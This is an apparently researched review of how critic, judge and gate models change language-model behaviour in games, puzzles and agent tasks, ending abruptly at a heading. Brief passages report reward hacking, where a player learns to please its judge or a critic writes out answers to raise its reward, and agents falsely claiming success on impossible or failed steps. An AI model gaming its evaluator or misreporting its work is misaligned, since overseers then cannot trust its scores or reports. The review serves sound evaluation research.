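# How external critic and judge models change the behaviour of language models in games and other interactive tasks

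## What critic and judge models do in an interactive task

Language models now play games, bargain over prices and carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers often add a second language model, which may comment on a move before it becomes final, score the whole performance afterwards, or supply the score from which the first model learns. A word game from 2023 is a simple example.

In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) had one copy of GPT-3.5 guess five-letter words in a variant of Wordle while another copy, the critic, commented on each guess. The guesser has six tries, starts from a verbal clue, and learns after each try which letters are right. In one game the clue was "uneven" and the guesser proposed "crook", because a crook has a bend in it. Before the guess was submitted, the critic objected that "uneven" could mean unequal or unbalanced instead of bent.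 The guesser switched to "lumpy", which a program then compared with the hidden answer, and only the final y was right. On the next turn the guesser proposed "gravy". The critic objected again, partly because the letters tried so far did not match those in the clue, which is irrelevant. The guesser changed its guess to "crinkl", which has six letters and is not a word, so the program ended the game.

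The *player* is the language model that makes the moves, guesses or messages in a task. A *critic* is a second model whose comments or warnings the player sees and can act on. A *judge* is a second model that scores or labels play, whether or not the player sees the result. A *gate* is a check that can stop an action, or send it back, before it takes effect. An *exact checker* is a program that uses fixed rules, not a model, to decide whether a move or solution is valid. An *episode* is one play of a task from first prompt to end, and a *transcript* is its written record. The *ground truth* is the answer or outcome that researchers test a judge's verdict against.

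In the Wordle game, the second copy of GPT-3.5 was a critic that could not block a guess, so the guesser could have kept "crook". The program was both an exact checker and a gate, since no six-letter guess could get past it. It was exact only about its own rules, so it could count letters but could not tell whether "lumpy" fits "uneven". Afoud and Wu (2026) note in *VReAct* that a fixed rule gives repeatable verdicts but not always correct ones, because it passes any error the rule does not cover. They use "gate" only for program checks, but in the wider sense a model that can stop an action is also a gate.

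### Four places where the second model can stand

**Before a move**, the second model can veto or advise. Afoud and Wu call a verdict binding if the controlling program enforces it, and advice if the player may ignore it. A veto directly changes only which actions are carried out, so the outcome also depends on how the player responds, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) shows. Its rule-based gate looked up the actual state of a database and blocked changes that policy forbade. On a task where the user tells a false story to obtain a cancellation, agents with the gate succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. On another task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, but the agent failed all five runs because it kept retrying after refusals and never found a permitted plan.

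Advice affects the player through the text it reads. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) gave the player an extra tool that calls a critic, at most three times per episode. The critic sees everything that has happened so far and writes an analysis with suggestions, which the player reads before choosing its next action. The player's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) do not change.

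**Between rounds**, a critic can act as a coach by reading the transcript of a finished attempt and writing notes for the next one. It may also receive the outcome, which isn't available to a critic in mid-game. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic receives the official score along with the transcript, and its instructions limit it to one or two suggestions, without praise.

Coaching seems to help much more when the coach has been trained to coach. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on FrozenLake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The model succeeded in 7.4% of games alone. Notes from an untrained copy of itself raised this to 23.4%, but just rereading its own first attempt raised it further, to 36.5%. With a coach trained on whether its notes led to success, the model reached 65.4%. The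 ranking was the same in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, though success rates were lower: 3.8% alone, 7.6% with the untrained coach, 10.6% with rereading and 23.6% with the trained coach.

**After the episode**, a judge reads the transcript and returns a score, a preference or a written verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context given to the judge, such as a scoring guide or reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. A judge with only those inputs cannot see a file, a database record or a web page that the transcript leaves out. Its verdict also cannot alter the episode. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) notes that a rejection at the end may leave a mistaken refund or cancellation in place. The verdict can still change how people use the result, such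 as whether they release an answer or which model they rank first.

**In training**, the judge's score becomes the reward used to adjust the player's weights, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Of the four positions, this one changes the player most deeply, because the change remains after the judge is removed. The player can also train on written comments. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a reviewer comments on every step a customer-service agent takes, and the agent later trains on the comments. The reviewer sees each step only after it has run and cannot block or undo it. Polezhaev and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both kept the player's weights fixed and trained only the critic that advised it, with the player's success as the critic's reward.

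### Accuracy, usefulness and adaptation

Researchers can ask whether a critic or judge model is accurate, whether it improves play, and whether the player changes its behaviour to suit it. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own experiment. To test accuracy, researchers compare the model's verdicts with ground truth. To test usefulness, they run the same tasks with and without the model and compare success. To test adaptation, they have to check whether the judge's scores diverge from ground truth once the player has had an incentive to raise those scores.

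An accurate critic can still make play worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict from a partial episode whether the player would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the player's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this lowered one player's success rate by about 26 percentage points. The largest significant gain was 2.8 points, for another player in a household game where it nearly always failed without intervention. Interrupting can rescue a failing episode, but it can also disrupt one that was going well, and the critic's accuracy does not determine which happens more often.

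A stronger critic does not guarantee better advice either. Polezhaev and colleagues gave the large model Kimi K3 questions that require evidence from several passages. It answered 38.6% correctly alone, 30.2% with a second Kimi K3 prompted but not trained to act as its critic, and 51.0% with a far smaller critic trained on whether players went on to succeed. Developers who train critics have begun to treat accurate judgment and useful advice as separate goals. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones ("discriminability"), then trains it to give feedback that leads to better answers ("helpfulness") while trying to preserve the first skill. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) applies the same split to models that write web pages. The critic reads only the requirements and the source code, and test runs of the page in a browser show whether its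 diagnosis was right and whether acting on it helped.

An interruption may help merely by making the player look again, so an improvement needs to be checked against a control. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, built a veto against agents that declare a step done when it has silently failed, and compared it with random vetoes issued at the same rate. In a simulated web shop and a phone simulator, their veto brought gains of about 5 points over no veto. It also beat the random vetoes, which ties the gains to the content of the verdict.

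Adaptation is the hardest of the three to see, because the judge's scores cannot reveal it. If a player trains on a judge's verdicts and its scores rise, it may be playing better, or it may only have learned what the judge scores highly. Telling the two apart requires a measure not used in training, such as an exact checker or a human panel. In *TactiNavi*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite benchmark studies in which evaluation became unreliable once the evaluator became part of the improvement process, and they designed their own release test to stay outside it. A related problem affects critics. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on self-contained problems, such as mathematics, a critic rewarded for the player's success can learn to write out the full solution for the player to copy, which raises the reward without teaching the critic to give advice.

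### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can accept something wrong, which is a *false pass*, or reject something right, which is a *false alarm*. Its *precision* is the share of its rejections that are justified, and its *recall* is the share of all real errors that it rejects.

A critic's precision and recall can differ widely. Before a computer-using agent starts a task, the gate in *CURA* (2026) decides whether the task is possible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones, so its precision was 100% and its recall about 74%. The agent claimed success on all seven impossible tasks that the gate let through. Zhang and colleagues ran a checker over finished customer-service episodes. The checker used the same model as the player and read at most the last eight messages. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong episodes and 16 of 92 correct ones, so its precision was 84% and its recall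 61%.

False alarms also add up when a critic checks every step, as *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) shows. If a critic wrongly stops a good step with probability ε, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in T good steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the chance over 20 steps is about 64%. If the critic checks only the two steps that commit the agent to something irreversible, the chance falls to about 10%.

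Many papers give one overall figure, the share of cases on which judge and experts agree. This can flatter a judge badly when errors are rare, and the judge of TactiNavi shows how. TactiNavi is an AI coach that advises players of a commercial open-world game on matters such as which characters to field. Liu and colleagues used a language model to label its replies correct or incorrect, and tested the labels against those of game experts on 154 turns that they had held back for the purpose. Judge and experts agreed on 89.0% of turns. Yet the judge's precision in detecting errors was 55.6% and its recall 52.6%. Scaled up to 1,000 turns, the figures look like this:

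| | Judge: incorrect | Judge: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: incorrect | 65 | 58 | 123 |
| Experts: correct | 52 | 825 | 877 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 825 replies that neither the judge nor the experts faulted. A judge that approved every reply would agree with the experts on 87.7% of turns, only slightly less often than the real judge, but would catch no errors.

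*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each side assigned "incorrect" labels at random but at its own observed rate. Both would assign "incorrect" with probability 0.117 × 0.123, or about 0.014, and "correct" with probability 0.883 × 0.877, or about 0.774, for a total of about 0.79. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0, the score of the judge that approves everything, is no better than chance.

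If everything it did not reject counts as a pass, Zhang and colleagues' checker agreed with the ground truth on 69% of episodes, 20 percentage points less than TactiNavi's judge. But about 60% of those episodes were wrong, so chance agreement was only 49%, and the checker's kappa is about 0.40, not far from that of TactiNavi's judge.

The ground truth in TactiNavi is uncertain, since the experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.69. The sample is also small. The published percentages fit a count of 19 errors by the experts, of which the judge found 10, so a 95% interval for its recall runs from roughly 32% to 73%. When Liu and colleagues added program checks on matters such as whether the player owns a recommended character, agreement with the experts fell to 85.7% and kappa to 0.42. This may be because a reply can break a narrow rule even when the experts don't think the advice is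 wrong.

The judge may serve reasonably well for comparing average quality across versions of the coach, because its false alarms and false passes nearly cancel out. It marks 11.7% of replies as wrong, close to the experts' 12.3%. If it were used to screen individual replies, however, it would let through almost half of the bad ones and block about 52 good ones in every 1,000 replies. The judge also runs on the same underlying model as the coach, so a misunderstanding of the game that produces a wrong reply may also lead the judge to approve it. The close match in error rates might not hold if the model behind either one changed.

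## Word-guessing games with a model that checks each guess

Chalamalasetti and colleagues built three versions of Wordle in 2023. In the first, the guesser has only the letter feedback. The second adds a clue from a New York Times crossword, and the third has both the clue and a critic. The game in which a critic's feedback led GPT-3.5 to abandon "crook" used the third version. The second and third versions differ only in the critic and the accompanying instructions, so comparing them shows whether the critic helps. Each version used 30 target words, ten from each third of a list sorted by word frequency.

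### From "screen" to "panel"

In one game GPT-4 played both guesser and critic, and the clue was "display". The guesser proposed "screen", which has six letters, and explained that the word has five. The program running the game, which the paper calls the Game Master, replied that the word must have exactly five letters and asked for another. The guesser then proposed "panel", because a panel can be a type of display.

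This guess had the right form, so the program passed it to the critic along with the guesser's explanation. The critic agreed that "panel" was a suitable five-letter word related to "display". The program relayed that opinion, the guesser repeated "panel", and the program logged that the guess had not changed. The guesser received letter feedback only after this exchange. "Panel" was wrong, but the guesser inferred that the answer ended in "el" and proposed "level". That word fits the letters but has no obvious link to "display", a weakness that a critic might usefully point out. The published excerpt ends before the critic's reply.

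The program also asks for a new guess if a five-letter word is missing from its list of 12,953 allowed guesses. If a guess has the wrong length or a reply has the wrong format, the program usually gives the model two more chances before aborting the game.

The critic sees the clue, the guess, the explanation and any earlier letter feedback, but not the answer. It therefore has no information that the guesser lacks and can only catch faults in reasoning. By that standard, approving "panel" was not a mistake, and the guesser's instructions warn that agreement does not confirm a guess. The two models' prompts also differ on what happens when the critic disagrees. The critic's prompt states that the guesser will make another guess, while the guesser's prompt allows it to keep its original one.

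A critic can also object for a bad reason. In an example printed with the prompts, the clue is again "display" and the guesser opens with "shelf". The critic disagrees on the grounds that its letters do not match the feedback, although there is no feedback before the first guess. The guesser still switches to "stand".

### Did the critic help?

A model that finds the word on guess *t* earns 100/*t* points, so a win on the second guess earns 50. A loss earns nothing, and the average excludes aborted games. The table gives results for four of the nine models that Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested, each acting as its own critic. In each cell, the first figure is for the clue alone and the second is for the clue and critic together.

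| Model | Games completed | Words found | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 73% → 80% | 49.67 → 49.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% → 77% | 27% → 20% | 28.57 → 13.19 |
| Claude v1.3 | 100% → 46% | 47% → 14% | 30.56 → 30.77 |
| GPT-3 | 37% → 23% | 20% → 13% | 31.36 → 50.00 |

GPT-4 found 23% of the words in plain Wordle, so the clue accounts for most of its success. The critic's contribution is much less clear, because two sets of results disagree on whether it improved GPT-4's success or its speed. In the first set, GPT-4 found two more words with the critic, but its average score, which reflects speed, fell slightly. In the second, which covers only five models, it found about two fewer words with the critic (63% against 70%), but its score rose from 47.89 with the clue to 50.11 with the critic. The paper's discussion gives this second pair of scores and concludes that GPT-4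 benefits from criticism by another copy of itself.

Neither pair of scores establishes a gain or a loss. Scores vary a great deal from word to word, since a lucky first guess earns 100 and a failure earns 0, and their standard deviation is around 40. The standard error of an average over 30 games is therefore

40 / √30 ≈ 7.3

and the standard error of the difference between two such averages, treated as independent, is √(7.3² + 7.3²), or about 10.3. A 95% interval extends about 20 points either side of the measured difference. The measured differences were −0.56 and +2.22, so the critic could have helped GPT-4 considerably, harmed it considerably, or done nothing. To distinguish a gain of 2.22 points from zero in this way, researchers would need about 2,500 games per version, which is more than the 2,269 target words for which the team had clues. A word-by-word comparison could need fewer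 games if both versions used the same words.

The noise also appears in the clue-only game, which involves no second model. The five-model table lists two GPT-4 scores for that game, 47.06 and 47.89, under different pairings.

Claude's result is less likely to be due to chance. It completed every game with the clue but fewer than half with the critic. Its average score barely changed because the average excludes aborted games. GPT-3's average score rose even though it found fewer words. Multiplying each score by the share of games completed gives a fairer picture. On this measure, Claude falls from about 31 to 14 and GPT-3.5 from about 27 to 10, while GPT-3 stays near 12. GPT-3.5 completed only five fewer games out of 30, so chance could explain that part of its decline.

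Extra chances for error probably explain much of the loss. Each guess takes one model reply without a critic but three with one (a proposal, an opinion and a final guess), and each reply must follow a strict format. Changing a guess is also risky. After an objection, GPT-3.5 replaced "gravy" with "crinkl", even though its explanation stated that "crinkl" was not a valid English word. A system that tolerated small lapses in format might lose fewer games, so the drop in completion reflects the strictness of the program as much as the value of criticism.

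A stronger critic did not raise GPT-3.5's score above what it achieved without a critic. GPT-3.5 scored 10.42 with GPT-4 as critic, 13.19 with its own critic and 28.57 with none. The gap was smaller in the five-model results, where it scored 18.21 with GPT-4 as critic, 15.38 with its own critic and 18.52 with none. In those results, GPT-3.5 found about ten words with GPT-4 as critic and five without a critic, but it needed more guesses to find them. GPT-4 found about 19 words whether its critic was GPT-3.5 or another GPT-4.

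### What the guesser did with the advice

These results are hard to explain without knowing how often guessers changed their word after the critic disagreed, and whether the new word was better. If guessers ignore the critic's objections, the remedy is different than if the objections lead them to replace good guesses with worse ones. Chalamalasetti and colleagues counted how often guessers changed or kept a guess after hearing the critic, and how often they repeated an earlier guess, but the paper does not report these rates. They also did not measure whether the critic's verdicts were correct, so its accuracy is unknown.

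The paper's hand check of the guessers' reasoning in plain Wordle suggests why a copy of the guesser makes a poor critic. The team read 50 explanations by GPT-3.5 and 47 by GPT-4, all from games with common words. GPT-3.5 misdescribed the letter feedback in 52% of its explanations. In another 46% it described the feedback correctly but drew a wrong or incomplete conclusion, such as proposing a word with letters already ruled out. Only one of its 50 guesses was sound throughout. GPT-4 misdescribed the feedback in 4% of its explanations and drew a wrong or incomplete conclusion from correctly described feedback in another 70%.

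A critic has to perform the same two steps to judge whether a guess fits the feedback. GPT-3.5 as a critic would often misread the letters, and GPT-4 would often miss what they imply. A program could make these letter checks without error. This advantage matters more in planning puzzles, where exact checkers can test whole solutions. The critic's distinctive contribution would be to judge whether a word fits the clue, which these experiments do not measure separately.

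### Newer models and the missing comparison

Language models play plain Wordle much better than they did in 2023. On Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Wordle*, a leaderboard that uses 100 uncommon words, GPT-5 scored 94% and the smaller o3-mini 90%, and both models are now old. GPT-4 scored 23% on clembench, and the gap is too large to be explained entirely by the different words and prompts. A critic now has far fewer failures to correct in the basic game, but each unnecessary objection can still lead the model to abandon a good guess.

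The clembench team has continued to update its games but has not settled what effect the critic has. In *clembench-2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024), team members played as human experts and scored 72 in plain Wordle. They left out the clue and critic versions because these were only variants of the main game, so there is no human baseline for playing with a critic. The 72 is not comparable with the 2023 scores because the team had corrected some scoring rules. Under the 2023 rules, even a win on the third guess earned only 33.

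The human players averaged 86.93 over plain Wordle and three other games. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3-mini, the best model on its leaderboard, scored 82.23 on the same games. Chalamalasetti and colleagues still list the critic version of Wordle among the current games on the project's website.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) later ran the critic version with eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B performed very differently in the clue and critic versions despite their similar size, so size alone does not determine performance.

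Momentè and colleagues also compared the models' ranking in each game with their ranking on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the critic version and 0.71 for the clue version, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The first figure fits the idea that success with a critic depends partly on obeying the format, but with only eight models, the difference between the two figures means little. The study compares models with one another, not the same model with and without a critic, so it doesn't answer the 2023 question.

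### When the second model supplies the answers

In Wordle, a program supplies the letter feedback, so the guesser can rely on it even if the critic's comments are wrong. In some other guessing games, players ask open questions in ordinary language, which such a program can't answer, so a second model acts as judge. Its answers are the only evidence the player gets.

The simplest case is twenty questions. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (2023) introduced the Entity-Deduction Arena, in which a judge knows a secret entity and answers "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" while a guesser tries to identify it in as few questions as possible. The judge sees only the entity and the current question, not the earlier conversation, because the researchers found that extra information tended to confuse it.

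This restriction makes the judge easier to check. Each answer depends on just two things, so a person can mark it without reading the rest of the game. However, the judge cannot detect when a new answer contradicts an old one, so the guesser may have to reason from inconsistent answers with no way to tell which is wrong.

A judge's rare errors add up over a game, just as false alarms do when a critic checks every step. A judge that answered 2% of questions wrongly would give at least one wrong answer in about a third of 20-question games. A wrong "no" early in the game can lead the guesser to rule out the right entity and everything like it. The guesser may then lose despite asking sensible questions, and the benchmark will record the loss as poor planning. Using the same judge for every guesser makes comparisons fairer, but one guesser may still ask more of the questions that the judge gets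 wrong.

### Ruling on a whole story

Lateral-thinking puzzles give the judge a harder task. The player hears a strange outcome and must work out the story behind it by asking questions. In the puzzle that gave the "turtle soup" genre its name, a man orders turtle soup in a restaurant, drinks it and shoots himself. The hidden story is that companions once fed him his wife's flesh and told him it was turtle soup, and he realises what he ate when he tastes real turtle soup.

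The judge's permitted answers affect how much a player can learn. In *Weak-eval-Strong* (2024), the judge may answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". *What to Ask Next?* (2025) adds "unknown", so the judge can distinguish details the story doesn't specify from details that are irrelevant to the solution. Without "unknown", the judge has to give one of the other answers when asked about an unspecified detail, and the player may treat an invented fact as part of the story.

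The judge in *Weak-eval-Strong* also decides whether the player's final explanation is correct. If it accepts a wrong explanation, the game ends and the player gets credit for a story it has not worked out. If it rejects a correct one, the player goes back to asking questions and may abandon the right answer. The judge may also give subtle hints after a wrong answer, and it is instructed to guide the player towards understanding the puzzle. A player's success can therefore depend partly on how generous the judge is, which makes it harder to compare players that faced different judges.

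*TurtleBench* (2024) allows the rulings to be studied outside the game. It pairs each puzzle and its hidden story with a list of guesses, so a model can rule on them one at a time and researchers can compare its rulings with people's. Some guesses are hard to judge even for a model that knows the whole story. One guess about the soup puzzle is that the soup "is different from what he imagined". That is true in the sense that real turtle soup did not taste as the man remembered. A stricter judge could reject it, because the man's discovery was about what he had eaten before, not about a disappointed expectation. Where people would disagree about such a guess, a judge's apparent error may only reflect a different standard of strictness.

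In a version of the game Balderdash that Hejabi and colleagues built in 2024, several language models write false but plausible definitions of an obscure word, and a guesser has to pick out the true definition. According to *Geometry of Knowledge Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models* (2025), a referee model judges how similar the definitions are to detect the truth, and the players struggled with very rare words.

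The referee has to recognise when two differently worded definitions mean the same thing. If it accepts a definition that is merely close, it scores a good bluff as a correct definition. If it rejects a correct paraphrase, it scores that paraphrase as a bluff, and a guesser who then picks it may be marked as fooled. Either error distorts the game's measure of deception. Rare words make the problem worse, because a referee that has not learned the word's meaning can only compare the wording of the definitions.

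## Planning puzzles: exact checkers, model critics and mistaken criticism

A program can check whether a solution to a planning puzzle is correct, so researchers can count a model critic's mistakes and also replace the critic with the program to see what better checking would achieve. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) did both in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, using GPT-4 and 100 problems from Blocksworld. In this standard test, a hand moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks, and it can't pick up a block with another on top.

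The exact checker was VAL, a program that follows a plan one action at a time. It accepts the plan only if the rules allow each action when it occurs and the final arrangement meets the goal.

### Propose, check, send back, retry

The player writes a complete plan, and a critic or an exact checker examines it. If the verdict is "valid", the loop stops and that plan is the answer. Otherwise, the program running the loop adds the objection to the prompt and asks for another plan, for up to 15 rounds. The critic has more power here than in Wordle, where the guesser could keep a word the critic disliked.

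Even an exact checker can reject a correct answer when it first has to extract that answer from ordinary text. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a full run of GPT-4 and an exact checker on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 received 1, 1, 4 and 6. Its first two answers had unbalanced brackets. Its third reply contained a correct answer, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but the checker rejected it as malformed because a sentence about division by zero came first. GPT-4 then dropped the final 1, which left an expression that equals 24 but uses only three of the numbers. Its next three attempts came to 15, 18 and 17, and the checker accepted the eighth.

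### How false passes held the critic back

Valmeekam and colleagues compared GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with a second GPT-4 as critic, and GPT-4 with VAL.

| Method | Problems solved (of 100) | Average plans per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 40 | 1.00 |
| Model critic | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88 | 4.18 |

The critic accepted the final plan on 92 problems, but 38 of those plans were invalid. On the other eight problems the rounds ran out, once after the critic had wrongly rejected a valid final plan. VAL would have sent the 38 invalid plans back for another attempt, so these false passes are enough to account for its 33-problem lead over the critic. The critic's verdicts on final plans were right 61% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance (kappa of about 0.15).

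The critic passed 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84%), but this rate overstates how often it passed invalid plans overall. The loop stops at the first plan the critic accepts, so every invalid plan it passes becomes a final plan, while the invalid plans it rejected earlier are not counted. An average of 3.48 plans per problem implies that it rejected about 250 plans before the final ones. On a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed 18.6% of the invalid ones.

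That lower rate is still too high for a long loop, because false passes add up over rounds as false alarms do over steps. If the critic's verdicts were independent, a player that proposed only invalid plans would have about a 95% chance of getting one accepted within 15 rounds.

Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the critic may not account for all of the improvement from 40 to 55 either, because the loop also gives the player more attempts. However, when Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, with no critic, GPT-4 solved only 42% of Blocksworld problems. More attempts help little without a way to recognise a good one, so the critic probably contributed to the improvement.

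### When checking made the answer worse

Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to four tasks, with 100 problems each. In graph colouring, the player must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the action and property names disguised. In the table, "fresh attempts" means GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times, without seeing its earlier answers or any criticism, until an exact checker accepted one. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a critic.

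| Task | First answer | Model critic | Exact checker, first error named | Fresh attempts, exact checker | Critic's false-pass rate | Critic's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

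With the model critic, the loop did worse than the first answer on three of the four tasks. The losses of two problems in the Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld could be chance, but the fall in graph colouring from 16 to 2 is too large for that.

The harm in graph colouring came from the critic rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%), so a player that found a correct answer almost always had to replace it, and often ran out of rounds with a worse one. The critic also rejected 93.5% of incorrect colourings, so its objections gave the player almost no information about whether an answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy of 72.4% is misleading, because rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

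The written criticism was often false. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check 100 correct colourings. In 72 cases it invented a connection between two points, typically two that shared a colour, and in 29 it misstated a point's colour. Only two of the 100 critiques contained neither mistake. More rarely, GPT-4 reversed the rule and objected that two connected points had different colours. It invented fewer errors in random colourings, but these contained so many real errors that a guess was more likely to identify one.

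Asking the critic to reason step by step before its verdict raised its accuracy on the Game of 24 from 87% to 98.8%. The loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with an exact checker. The critic needed 17 times as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces). In graph colouring, the critic still rejected 60% of correct answers after the same change, and the loop solved none of the problems.

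Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of criticism hardly matters if the checker is exact and the player has enough attempts. Their results support this in graph colouring and the Game of 24, where 25 fresh attempts beat every form of feedback. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when told only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when VAL also identified the first error. This large gap suggests that accurate, specific criticism can help a player repair a plan.

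### LLM-Modulo, and what reasoning models changed

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turned these findings into a design. A language model proposes plans, and external checkers test them against hard requirements, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within budget. The system returns a plan only after all of these checkers approve it. Model critics may comment only on softer matters, such as style and the user's preferences. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt. The language model can also translate plans into the formats the checkers need and help experts write the rules.

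The design guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies the checkers, but the model may never propose such a plan. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write. Kambhampati and colleagues report roughly a sixfold improvement over the baselines within ten rounds on a travel-planning benchmark, where the best earlier methods had succeeded on 0.7% of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

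The claim in their title has not held up. Results began to change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, but only 23.6% of 110 larger ones. It recognised only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and wrote full plans for most of the others. By late 2025, an agent built on o3 identified every impossible scenario in the Blocksworld simulation of *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), but solved only 60% to 80% of the possible ones.

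Later models compete with specialised planning software. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 none. Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL, which was worthwhile because even the best model failed on 115 tasks. Stronger models leave fewer errors to catch, but where an exact checker exists, it can still find them with little computation.

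Model critics have improved too. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had a model criticise its own plans without an exact checker. They gave the critic the rules for each action and instructed it to check each step in order, testing whether the action was possible and working out the resulting state. This is essentially VAL's procedure in text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques of each plan, Gemini's results came close to those of a loop with an exact checker.

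Model critics can therefore do better than they did in 2023. The prompt can't fully explain the difference, because Stechly and colleagues had also tried step-by-step checking in Blocksworld, and GPT-4 then solved 53% instead of 55%. The model also matters, since Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on Blocksworld from Bohnet and colleagues' method.

### Training a player to tell good criticism from bad

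A player that can't judge criticism will give up correct answers when a poor critic objects, however well it solves problems alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to train this judgment directly with the Critic-Discernment Game, described in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. The player answers a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If it is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The player isn't told which critic it faces and must decide whether to change its answer.

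The rewards are as follows, where η is a bonus for being right at the first attempt:

| First answer | Critic | Final answer | Player's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Misleading | Right | 1 + η | 0 |
| Right | Misleading | Wrong | η | 1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Helpful | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The player receives criticism whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can't treat an objection alone as evidence of a mistake and has to check the objection's content. Wang and colleagues collected many games, kept the successful examples for each role, trained the models on them, and repeated the process once. They included a misleading critique in the training set only if it fooled the player in more than 75% of repeated trials, so the misleading critiques the player faced in the second round were more persuasive.

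Before training, the player (Llama 3.1 8B) kept its right answer in only 24.0% of games against the untrained misleading critic. Two rounds of training raised this to 56.3%, a large improvement, but the player still abandoned its right answer in more than 40% of games against a weak misleading critic.

The game had only a small effect on ordinary mathematics. Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 49.4% to 51.7% on the harder MATH500. Training on correct solutions produced similar gains. The game made more difference when the model had to check work. On MATH500, its accuracy in judging whether a given step was wrong rose from 55.4% to 67.5%. On GSM8K, rechecking its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 1.5 points before the game but raised it by 0.7 points afterwards.

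Training seems to need both critics, because a player can succeed by ignoring all criticism if it is always misleading, or by accepting all of it if it is always helpful. Wang and colleagues report that training with a single critic made self-correction worse than no training at all. This holds in their MATH500 results, where rechecking raised the original model's score by 1.0 point but lowered the score by 3.0 points after training with only the misleading critic and by 0.5 points after training with only the helpful one. On GSM8K, however, both single-critic models did slightly better than the original.

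### Does a stern tone help?

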